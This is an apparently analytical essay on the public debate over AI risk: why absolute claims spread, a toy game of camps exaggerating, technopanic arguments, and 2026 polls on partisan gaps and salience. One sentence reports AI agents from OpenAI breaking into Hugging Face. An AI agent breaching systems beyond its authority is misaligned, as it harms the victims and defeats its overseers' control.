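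The paper's title goes slightly beyond its measurements. The researchers counted all references to opponents, hostile or not, so they included a liberal outlet's post saying only that Donald Trump had been impeached. But posts about opponents drew unusually many of Facebook's "angry" and "haha" reactions, so it is reasonable to interpret them as hostile or mocking. In the AI debate, the equivalent would be naming "doomers" or "Big Tech". That may not work as well, since most people don't belong to an AI camp in the way they belong to a party.

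Those studies are all correlational, but Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed experiments run by Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. The site showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and recorded which ones they clicked. Across 12,448 usable experiments, one extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and one extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, an extra negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times the headline was shown.

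An effect of three clicks in 10,000 may matter to an editor with millions of readers, but it is probably too small to push careful claims out of the news by itself. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain, 9.9 per cent, from combining negativity with words about group identity.

Both papers rely on Upworthy's archive, so the second is not an independent replication. According to *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), two teams had earlier submitted papers with almost identical results in the same week, then merged them. Both teams had also used this archive, so their matching results are not an independent replication either. Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023) notes that the data date from 2013 to 2015 and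 that readers may behave differently now.

Which emotions help a post spread also depends on its subject. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that negative language predicted more retweets of posts about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, while positive language did not. But *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that joyful tweets about research got 25.6 per cent more retweets than tweets with no particular emotion. "AI will cure every disease" is as absolute as "AI will kill everyone", and may spread just as well among people who want to hear it.

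A bigger problem is that none of these researchers measured absoluteness. "AI will kill everyone" and "there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone" contain the same frightening verb, so a dictionary count can't distinguish them. The direct test would be to write several claims about AI with and without qualifications, show them to people at random, and count how many share each version. If people shared the qualified versions just as often, the appeal of alarming words would not explain why the qualifications disappear.

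### The dial of progress

Some people take absolute positions on purpose. In "The Dial of Progress" (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he considered highly intelligent, had answered warnings of extinction with arguments he thought were bizarrely poor. He suggested that they had given up on nuance in public and were choosing their words for effect.

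1. The public and politicians don't judge technologies one at a time. They respond to a general mood for or against progress, as if society had a single dial covering AI, housing, energy and everything else.
2. Any public statement turns the dial up or down a little, and listeners ignore the conditions attached to it.
3. The dial is already too low, which leaves people poorer than they need to be.
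4. Admitting that AI could cause extinction therefore does harm everywhere, even if it is true and the speaker wants only one narrow rule.
5. The rules that result will miss the real danger anyway. They will protect established companies and restrict everyday uses of AI.
6. Someone who wants progress should therefore praise it in public without exception, and leave extinction risk to quiet work among specialists.

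Anyone who accepts all this has a good reason to sound more certain than they are. Mowshowitz didn't accept all of it, but he thought something like the dial existed. His main example was COVID-19, when people mostly argued for more restrictions or fewer, without asking which ones did any good. He also noted that advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings became more sensible over time, which weakens the second premise. He credited this to people who kept supporting the sensible version of each measure and opposing the stupid one.

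One of his readers drew the opposite lesson from masks. Early in the pandemic, officials discouraged the public from wearing them, partly because hospitals were short of supplies. The reader thought officials had simplified the message until it was wrong because they assumed people couldn't follow the real reason. Another reader said the dial may be self-fulfilling. If every prominent speaker acts as though there is only one dial, the public never hears a position that would require two.

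People can hold separate views on separate technologies. Mowshowitz wants much more housing and energy, yet fears advanced AI. Andreessen published "It's Time to Build" in 2020 and opposed plans for denser housing in his own town two years later. These examples suggest that speakers may be mistaken if they believe the public's views on different technologies rise and fall together. The theory could still be right, because it requires only that some speakers believe this.

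The more serious objection is that Mowshowitz was guessing at motives. Cowen and Andreessen may simply think the risk is small, and Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies. Comparing what a person tells specialists with what they tell the public would help test this. Someone who dismisses the risk as firmly in both settings is probably not managing a dial. The first premise is easier to test, because a survey could show whether people's support for AI, nuclear power and house-building is correlated, as it should be if the premise is right. Politicians would be a poor sample because they also take cues from their parties.

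### The toxoplasma of rage

The dial argument explains why a speaker might refuse to concede anything. Scott Alexander's "The Toxoplasma of Rage" (2014) explains why activists might also choose the most doubtful example to represent their cause. Alexander begins with PETA, an animal-rights group that had offered to pay the overdue water bills of families in Detroit if they gave up meat. Many more people have heard of PETA than of Vegan Outreach, which pursues similar aims without causing controversy.

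Alexander argues that people use causes to show which group they belong to. Condemning something that everyone condemns doesn't show this, but defending a case that outsiders doubt is a much better sign of loyalty, and the defender has to face their objections. Opponents spread the same case because it makes the group look foolish. A convincing case gives neither side anything to argue about, so fewer people repeat it.

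Alexander compares a divisive story to *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that passes from cats to rodents and back. The story passes from one camp to its enemies and back, and each camp's anger produces more copies. Steven Pinker's retelling of the paperclip story fits this pattern. A rule that companies must report serious accidents would be much less useful to either Pinker or Eliezer Yudkowsky for showing where they stand.

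Alexander's argument is persuasive partly because he chose the examples. He contrasted the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, where witnesses disagreed about what happened, with the death of Eric Garner, which was on video and which far more people condemned. He argued that Brown's death attracted more attention because it was more divisive. But an undisputed case can also spread widely if it is shocking enough. The killing of George Floyd in 2020 was also on video, and politicians of both parties condemned it at once, yet it led to some of the largest protests in American history.

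AI incidents would allow a fairer test of Alexander's theory. Researchers could take a set of incidents of similar severity, ask people from each camp how much they dispute the facts of each, and check whether the more disputed incidents received more coverage. If they didn't, that would be evidence against the theory.

### How talk of a race and talk of doom feed each other

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who had been discussing the subject in the Czech media, argued in "Talking publicly about AI risk" (2023) that the opposing sets of ideas about AI doom and about a race to build AI are partly symbiotic. People who believe in either usually think that extremely powerful AI is coming within their lifetimes and that whoever builds it will have great influence over the future. When either group argues for these shared premises, it also makes the other group's conclusion easier to believe.

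The race to build AI makes doom more plausible. Kulveit thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably done more to spread worry about AI than all previous safety outreach. Worry can also drive the race, because a person who becomes convinced that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful, and that someone will build it soon, may conclude that a responsible developer should build it first. His example was OpenAI, which Elon Musk helped to found partly because he worried about safety. Kulveit thought that founding OpenAI had probably advanced the technology more than all the campaigning by enthusiasts up to that point.

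He offered this as one way of looking at the debate, and some readers thought he had the balance wrong. One replied that publicity about doom may attract some people to AI companies but attracts many more to safety research and to campaigns for laws that would slow the companies down. Another rejected the premises the two groups share and found it frustrating to watch both promote them. People who see AI as normal technology hold roughly this position, which helps explain why they often criticize both camps together.

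The events of September 2026 fit both sides of this disagreement. Within four days of Jacob Coxon's warning, Trump talked about the need to win at AI and Dario Amodei called for slower development, though neither was necessarily responding to Coxon. Kulveit's argument would look weak if investment in advanced AI and the number of new companies regularly fell below their earlier trends after major warnings. It would look stronger if founders and new employees often said they joined the field because of the danger.

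### A game between two camps

Kulveit's camps help each other without meaning to. Opponents can also trap each other, and a simple game shows how.

Suppose safety advocates and light-touch advocates each choose between qualified and absolute claims, and compete for 10 points of public attention. If both choose the same style, each gets 5. If only one camp makes absolute claims, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Any camp that makes absolute claims then loses 2 points for inaccuracy, because its supporters prepare for the wrong things and some experts stop trusting it. All the numbers are invented. In each cell, the safety advocates' result comes first.

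| | Light-touch advocates qualified | Light-touch advocates absolute |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety advocates qualified** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **Safety advocates absolute** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the light-touch advocates make qualified claims, the safety advocates get 6 points for making absolute claims and 5 for making qualified ones. If the light-touch advocates make absolute claims, the safety advocates get 3 points for absolute claims and 2 for qualified ones. Absolute claims score higher in both cases, and the same is true for the light-touch advocates. So both sides make absolute claims and get 3 points each, when they could have had 5 each by making qualified ones. They still divide the attention equally, but both sides' claims are less accurate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

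The trap exists because absolute claims bring a camp 3 extra points of attention and a penalty of 2 points, whatever the other camp does. If the penalty rises above 3, qualified claims become the better choice in every case. With a penalty of 4, for example because reporters stop quoting people who exaggerate, a camp that switches to absolute claims gets 4 points instead of 5 against an opponent making qualified claims, and 1 instead of 2 against an opponent making absolute ones. Qualified claims also become the better choice if the penalty stays at 2 and the attention bonus falls below 2. The penalty must fall on the camp that exaggerates, because neither camp has much reason to change if the damage is a general decline in public understanding.

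Camps may also show restraint if they expect to face each other again. Suppose each camp qualifies its claims until the other exaggerates, and makes absolute claims from then on. Exaggerating gains a camp 1 point now and loses it 2 points in every later round, so a camp does no better by exaggerating if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Mowshowitz proposed something similar at the end of his essay. Safety advocates would campaign harder for housing and energy and direct their warnings to specialists, while champions of progress would either discuss extinction risk seriously or not discuss it.

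A truce like that is hard to keep because neither camp acts as one. A blogger who exaggerates gets the attention personally, while the whole camp shares the loss of credibility, and no leader of either camp can stop bloggers from exaggerating.

The game also assumes that dropping qualifications wins attention, which the attention studies didn't test, and it leaves out the possibility that a camp's radicals make its moderates look reasonable. Alexander and Pinker fit the game poorly, because both have large audiences and have made concessions to the other side. If many prominent people can make such concessions without losing their readers, the bonus for taking an absolute position is smaller than the game assumes.

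### Panic, or alarming events

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, mainly blame people who spread fear. A technopanic is an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, and they argue that companies, advocates and journalists all gain from this one. In what Weiss-Blatt calls "AI Panic Marketing", a company describes its product as dangerous because dangerous products sound powerful. In "Panic-as-a-Business", organizations spread fear of extinction and seek resources to prevent it. Journalists gain traffic, which their shrinking newsrooms need.

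Some of the few audience figures that concern AI come from newspapers. An editor at the Guardian said that its feature on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its feature on the best cases. A Financial Times column about slowing the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's site that day, according to its writer. Both claims come from social media posts by people involved, and the two Guardian features could differ in many ways besides how optimistic they are.

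Better evidence comes from other researchers' interviews with early signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and many were more concerned about present problems. One said he disagreed with almost every line. So people with much milder views can sign a frightening document, and readers who see only the letter and its signatures can't tell. The interviews don't show that anyone profited from this.

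Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI systems can pose real threats, but their method makes it too easy to find a panic. They count a call for sweeping regulation as one sign of panic, so anyone who concluded after careful study that AI needed strict international control would show that sign. They also look for incentives mainly among people who are alarmed about AI. Investors have a financial interest in people staying calm, and Thierer and Barkley worked for organizations that favour light regulation. That doesn't refute their argument, just as a safety group's funding doesn't refute the group's argument.

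Incentives also don't explain the timing well. Newspapers wanted readers and advocates wanted donations throughout 2025 and 2026, and several researchers had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. If those motives were constant, something else must have changed by September 2026.

Absolute positions may have spread because events had become more alarming. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and AI systems were doing things that sceptics had recently doubted they could do. On this view, people are worried because they see a real danger close by. This should be the default explanation, because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest.

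But events don't explain everything. The greatest surge of attention followed a resignation, two months after the attack. Extinction warnings also reached the front pages in 2023, before any comparable attack, although ChatGPT's sudden success was itself an event. And a break-in by AI agents doesn't explain why "AI will kill everyone" spreads instead of "companies can't reliably contain their agents", which describes the break-in much better. Most plausibly, events largely determine when people pay attention, while incentives and signalling affect which version of the claim they hear.

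Comparing incidents over time would help separate the two explanations. If alarm rose during a long quiet period, or if a staged test caused as much alarm as a real break-in, events would be a poor explanation for the alarm. If coverage closely followed the severity of incidents regardless of how the news business was doing, the technopanic account would be much weaker.

### The dispute over making enemies

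If naming an opponent attracts as much attention as Rathje and colleagues found, AI companies are an obvious opponent for safety advocates to name, but advocates disagree about whether to do so. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay by someone who shares their fear of extinction, argues that activists are making catastrophe more likely by encouraging groups to see each other as enemies. People who expect a rival to destroy them stop looking for agreements that would benefit both sides, and may attack first.

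The essay's public example is a message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, in which he claimed that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The essay's advice is to consider how often to mention hostility and to whom, which doesn't require lying about it where it exists. A private remark to a colleague does less damage than a post the whole industry will read.

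Several readers defended hostility in their replies. One pointed out that it is often one-sided, and that if the companies already treat safety advocates as enemies, advocates who refuse to respond are easier to defeat, while fighting back may get the companies to negotiate. Another argued that anger can be useful even against people who mean well, because it gets their potential victims to act. A third took a more absolute position, writing that people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies" and that no compromise with them is possible.

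Another objection was that honesty requires acknowledging that Sam Altman and Amodei appear to dislike each other. People who plan for cooperation between their companies need to know this, and their plans will rest on a false assumption if everyone politely avoids the subject.

Critics of hostility replied that one can condemn what people do without calling them evil. Someone who accepts that label may feel free to behave worse, and colleagues who might have talked them out of it may see no point in trying. Another reader warned that AI researchers are less likely to listen to a movement that considers them wicked. There was also a practical worry that messages like Yudkowsky's might lead a government to see AI companies as rivals and restrict their safety measures to assert its own authority.

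Nobody in the exchange produced data. The disagreement depends largely on whether people inside the companies can still be persuaded. There is some evidence that they can, because Coxon and Evan Hubinger both issued their warnings from Anthropic. Neither case shows whether outside hostility made speaking up easier or harder. Interviews with employees who considered a public warning, including those who decided against it, would be a good first step.

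## Measuring whether opinion has split

The quarrel over making enemies took place among people who follow AI closely. Most voters don't, and many of them worry about AI without belonging to a camp. Someone who says the public has split over AI may be referring to how worried people are, how far the parties differ, how important people consider the issue, or how much they dislike the other camp. Each needs its own measure, and one often changes without the others.

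The examples below come from two polls published in October 2026. For the first, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults. ABC's account of the results appears in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The second, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), covers registered voters.

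| Quantity | Question that measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level of concern | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% say bad (ABC) |
| Partisan gap | The same question, with the answers separated by party | 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans say bad, a gap of 16 points (ABC) |
| Salience | How important is AI to your vote? | 44% say very important (Pew) |
| Dislike of the other camp | How do you feel about people on the other side? | 61% dislike leaders who back data centres nearby (Pew) |

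These polls are much better evidence that Americans disagree about AI than that they dislike each other over it. Pew found that 75 per cent of Democratic voters and 44 per cent of Republican voters dislike leaders who support local data centres, but people may dislike such a politician because of noise or electricity bills and have nothing against a neighbour who loves ChatGPT. Political scientists usually measure dislike by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100, or how they would feel if their child married one. A pollster could ask the same questions about people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up.

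Opinion can also split without producing a partisan gap. If half of each party wanted to ban advanced AI and the other half wanted to build it faster, the country would be deeply divided but the gap would be zero, so it helps to look for divisions within parties as well. In the ABC poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans.

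### How the gap changes with the question

The ABC poll is useful because it put many questions about AI to the public in the same week.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% | 26 |
| Oppose a new data centre in own community | 81% | 76% | 58% | 23 |
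| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 |

The parties are as far apart on extinction as on whether AI is bad for society, and nearly twice as far apart on inequality. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The margin of error for a gap is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share of each party giving the answer and n is the number of people from that party. ABC put several questions to only half the sample. If about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans answered each of those, the margin is between 6 and 7 points for one gap and about 9 points for the difference between two gaps. The 14-point difference between the inequality and extinction gaps is therefore probably real, but the 3-point difference between gaps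 of 16 and 13 points may well be due to chance.

Whether Americans have split depends on which risk the pollster names. The parties have fought over inequality for generations, so people can answer a question about AI and inequality with an opinion they already hold. Few people have a partisan view on machines making people's decisions for them. Majorities of both parties also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and of AI eliminating many jobs.

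Majorities of both parties can agree even when the gap between the parties is wide. The gap on regulation is 26 points, yet most Republicans and most Democrats say the government is doing too little. The gap on whether AI is bad for society is only 16 points, but the parties are on opposite sides, because 51 per cent of Republicans call AI good for society. A legislator looking for votes from both parties has a better chance with regulation.

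Naming a politician in a survey question can make the gap between Democrats and Republicans much wider. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. In that survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI, a gap of 7 points. But 86 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points.

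### Four triggers that turn a new issue partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied state legislators when neither party had a settled position on AI. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed four pieces of legislation through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

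In the survey, 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The gap between the parties also varied with how AI was used. Some 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans saw police use as more risky than beneficial, while for self-driving cars the figures were 28 and 31 per cent.

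Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight.

1. **The definition of the problem.** Idaho's 2019 bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued about whether racial bias existed in such systems at all. The Republican sponsor then shifted his case to seeing inside the "black box". Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept the one for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.
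2. **The policy tool.** In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. It had no enforcement provisions, but a small block of Republicans voted against it.
3. **The people who take part.** Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it.
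4. **The policy area.** Each established area, such as policing or education, has its own lobbies and old disputes. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a friendlier area "subsystem shopping".

The cases don't show how much each trigger matters, because the triggers tend to occur together. The Colorado insurance bill combined a dispute about racial discrimination, a contest between business and civil rights groups, and an old argument about regulating markets. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators answered the survey. The researchers also chose only measures that passed, so they couldn't observe bills that failed because of partisanship. All of this happened before ChatGPT was released. Still, the first trigger fits the October poll well, since the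 poll's widest gap was on inequality, the risk that most resembles an existing party dispute.

Idaho's bill also shows that business doesn't always oppose regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft it because software that gets defendants released without bail threatens its members' income. Republicans who listen to industry may therefore support rules when AI endangers an established business.

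Democrats and Republicans may agree less than their votes suggest. Democrats may accept a weak disclosure rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to prevent further rules. Voters may also be ready to divide over AI. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already line up with political preferences.

### Whether the gap has grown or only the level

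Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021, but the gap had closed by 2025. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes the 2025 figures as 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats.

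Answers to some other repeated questions have become less negative. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. Fox News asks voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. Its *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that the share who said they were afraid or called AI dangerous fell from 16 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2026. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. People may have become less frightened of chatbots as they got used to them, but more convinced that chatbots are bad for schools.

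The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. In the summer, 39 per cent of respondents expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, statistically unchanged from the spring. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points to 61 per cent between the two surveys. Treating opposition to data centres as a measure of opinion on AI would therefore have suggested a backlash that the questions about AI itself didn't show.

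The partisan gap in 2026 is harder to follow because most of the party figures come from different questions. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that in 2025 Democrats were 6 to 9 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the economy, the environment and themselves. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives the party breakdown on regulation for early 2026, and Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* gives one for that spring with different wording.

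| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 2025 | AI will hurt the economy more than help it (EPIC) | 38% | 32% | 6 |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Spring 2026 | More regulation to limit harm to society (Navigator) | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| October 2026 | AI is bad for society (ABC) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
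| October 2026 | Government not doing enough to regulate AI (ABC) | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The last column can't be read as a trend, because differences in wording and method alone can produce a larger change than most events do. The two spring polls, for example, differ by 20 points on regulation. Annenberg's and ABC's questions on whether government is doing enough are the most similar, and their gaps are almost identical, even though Jacob Coxon's warning and the surge of attention in September came between the two polls.

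Overall views of AI also differ by party. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 2026, 61 per cent of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably, while 53 per cent of Republicans viewed it favourably. At most 47 per cent of Republicans can have viewed it unfavourably, so the gap in unfavourable views was already at least 14 points.

The gap between the parties has probably grown since 2025, with Democrats now more worried, but there is little sign that it widened in September. Not every autumn poll found a gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews in mid-September, concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". In an AP-NORC poll a few weeks later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence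 is developing too fast*.

The best test would be for Pew to repeat its 2021 question and publish the results by party. If each survey included 400 people from each party, the gap between the parties would have to change by about 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Why worried voters vote on other things

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th among 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), although AI had risen more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), from March, ranked it 30th of 40. Ten issues rank below AI in both lists, so the second ranking isn't a fall. Both rankings predate the events of September.

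The March ranking comes from a "maxdiff" experiment, in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. The pollster combines thousands of these choices into a ranking. People can't call everything important, as they can when they rate issues one by one. Pew's poll used separate ratings, and AI came 11th of 16 issues, with 44 per cent calling it very important to their vote. The economy came first with 84 per cent.

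Pew also found that 54 per cent of Democratic voters and 34 per cent of Republican voters considered AI very important. Part of this 20-point gap is not specific to AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports from a Gallup poll that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Across Pew's 16 issues, the share of voters who considered an issue very important averaged about 13 points higher among Democrats, so about 7 of the 20 points are specific to AI.

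The figure is much lower on an even stricter question, whether voters name AI as one of their two top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Only 6 per cent named AI as a top-two issue, although 27 per cent thought it was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. The title's "don't care" overstates this, since a person can care a great deal about the issue they rank third. Some may also not believe their answer about extinction firmly enough to act on it.

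A voter can rationally fear AI and still vote on something else, because a single vote has to cover every issue. Suppose a voter scores candidate A 3 points better on the cost of living and candidate B 5 points better on AI, but cares four times as much about the cost of living. A gains 12 points and B gains 5, so the voter chooses A despite preferring B on AI. If the voter sees no difference between the candidates on AI, the issue doesn't affect the choice, however frightening it is. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI.

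Exit polls suggest that the midterms went much the same way. When voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). The format of the question matters, though, because roughly nine in ten voters in the same poll called government corruption a major factor in their vote. A report that AI was "a factor" for some share of voters therefore can't show that it decided their votes. The same figure from two broadcasters may also be only one piece of evidence, because the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for a number of news outlets at once (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026).

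AI may matter more to voters who live near data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers* quotes an analysis by The Economist which found that Americans living near a data-centre site were about six points more likely to support the Democrats than those living further away. Six months earlier there had been no difference. That makes it less likely that these places were more Democratic all along, but they may differ in other ways that made them swing harder in 2026. Even if data centres caused the shift, the voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills, which a campaign about extinction wouldn't address.

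### Common traps in reading polls

Poll sponsors often have a stake in the answer. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), from a progressive pollster, reports that midterm voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits. The title attributes the election result to the issues, but voters can agree with a party about AI without voting for it because of AI. On the light-touch side, Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* introduces its poll with a choice between encouraging innovation while addressing "targeted risks" and "overregulating", which nobody favours because the word already means too much regulation.

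The think tank ITIF, which generally prefers light regulation, attacked Blue Rose's survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Its best objection is to a test advertisement claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Blue Rose was measuring how well such advertisements win support for Democrats. A campaign can legitimately measure that, but the results aren't evidence of what people who haven't seen the advertisement think about AI.

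ITIF is less convincing when it says that Blue Rose buried the "actual public sentiment", by which it means that 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 per cent pessimistic. In the same Blue Rose presentation, 18 per cent were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39 per cent pessimistic. Neither result is the definitive measure of public sentiment, and a partisan could honestly quote whichever suited the argument.

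The answers a poll offers matter as much as its question. In April, a Fox News poll found that 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent chose Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. In October, an ABC poll found that 26 per cent chose Democrats, 19 per cent chose Republicans and about half trusted neither. Each party's share was roughly half as large in the ABC poll, probably mainly because it let people reject both.

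Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57 per cent of a similar group agreed with the reverse. Pollsters can detect the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, and can partly avoid it by asking people to choose between two policy arguments.

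People also readily support a goal when the question mentions no drawbacks. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few people would say they wanted the opposite. Similar caution applies to the finding in the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 85 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans favour a federal agency to regulate AI. The small gap is good evidence that the idea isn't yet partisan, but support could fall and the gap could widen if a president of one party proposed the agency and opponents said what it would cost.

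Reporters can also make a low ranking sound high. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, based on Blue Rose's polling. That can be true of an issue ranked 29th if those three rank lower. In Pew's October figures, AI was 3 points above environment and climate policy, but 1 point below guns and 2 points below abortion, so the claim depends on which pollster's list the reporter uses.

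A final mistake is to treat one poll as a trend. ABC has an earlier reading for one of its AI questions. In April the public was about evenly divided over which party it trusted more on AI, and by October the Democrats led by 7 points. But Democrats were also ahead in voting intentions for the House that month, and a party that becomes more popular usually gains trust on many issues. To attribute the gain to the party's position on AI, a researcher would have to show that its lead on AI grew faster than its lead on unrelated issues.

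## Choosing which risks to talk about

Voters can fear extinction from AI and still vote on prices, so campaigners have to decide which risks to emphasize. Critics who focus on the harm AI already does want less public talk of extinction, which they say draws attention and money away from that harm. Some safety advocates also want less of it. They fear extinction themselves, but they doubt that warnings about it will get most people to act, and would rather campaign on AI's effects on jobs and children.

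### The distraction claim

A well-known version of the critics' argument is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the passage quoted on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the editors say that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also say such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

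The complaint about racing is close to Jan Kulveit's argument that ideas about doom and ideas about a race support each other, and the other complaint is about who gets to speak. Neither is strictly about distraction, a worry that is older than the editorial. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one academic said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

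In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp blame expected-value calculations for drawing attention to future disasters over present harms. These calculations multiply the size of a disaster by its probability to get the value of preventing it. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Counting all future generations makes the total so large that no present harm can match it. Müller and Spielkamp object that the 1 per cent is a personal judgment about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin flip. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives. They also argue that the method leaves no room for human rights, and that companies like it because it doesn't threaten their current business.

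This is a good objection to letting speculative numbers settle every priority, but not everyone who worries about extinction relies on such numbers. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent can ignore future generations and still be alarmed. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

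That dispute is about which risks deserve attention. A separate factual question, which has four parts, is whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

- **Public worry:** people who hear about extinction become less concerned about bias or lost jobs.
- **Media space:** editors run stories about extinction instead of stories about present harms.
- **Research money:** funders pay for work on future systems with money that would otherwise have gone to present problems.
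- **Lawmakers' time:** legislators hold hearings and write bills on catastrophe and neglect everything else.

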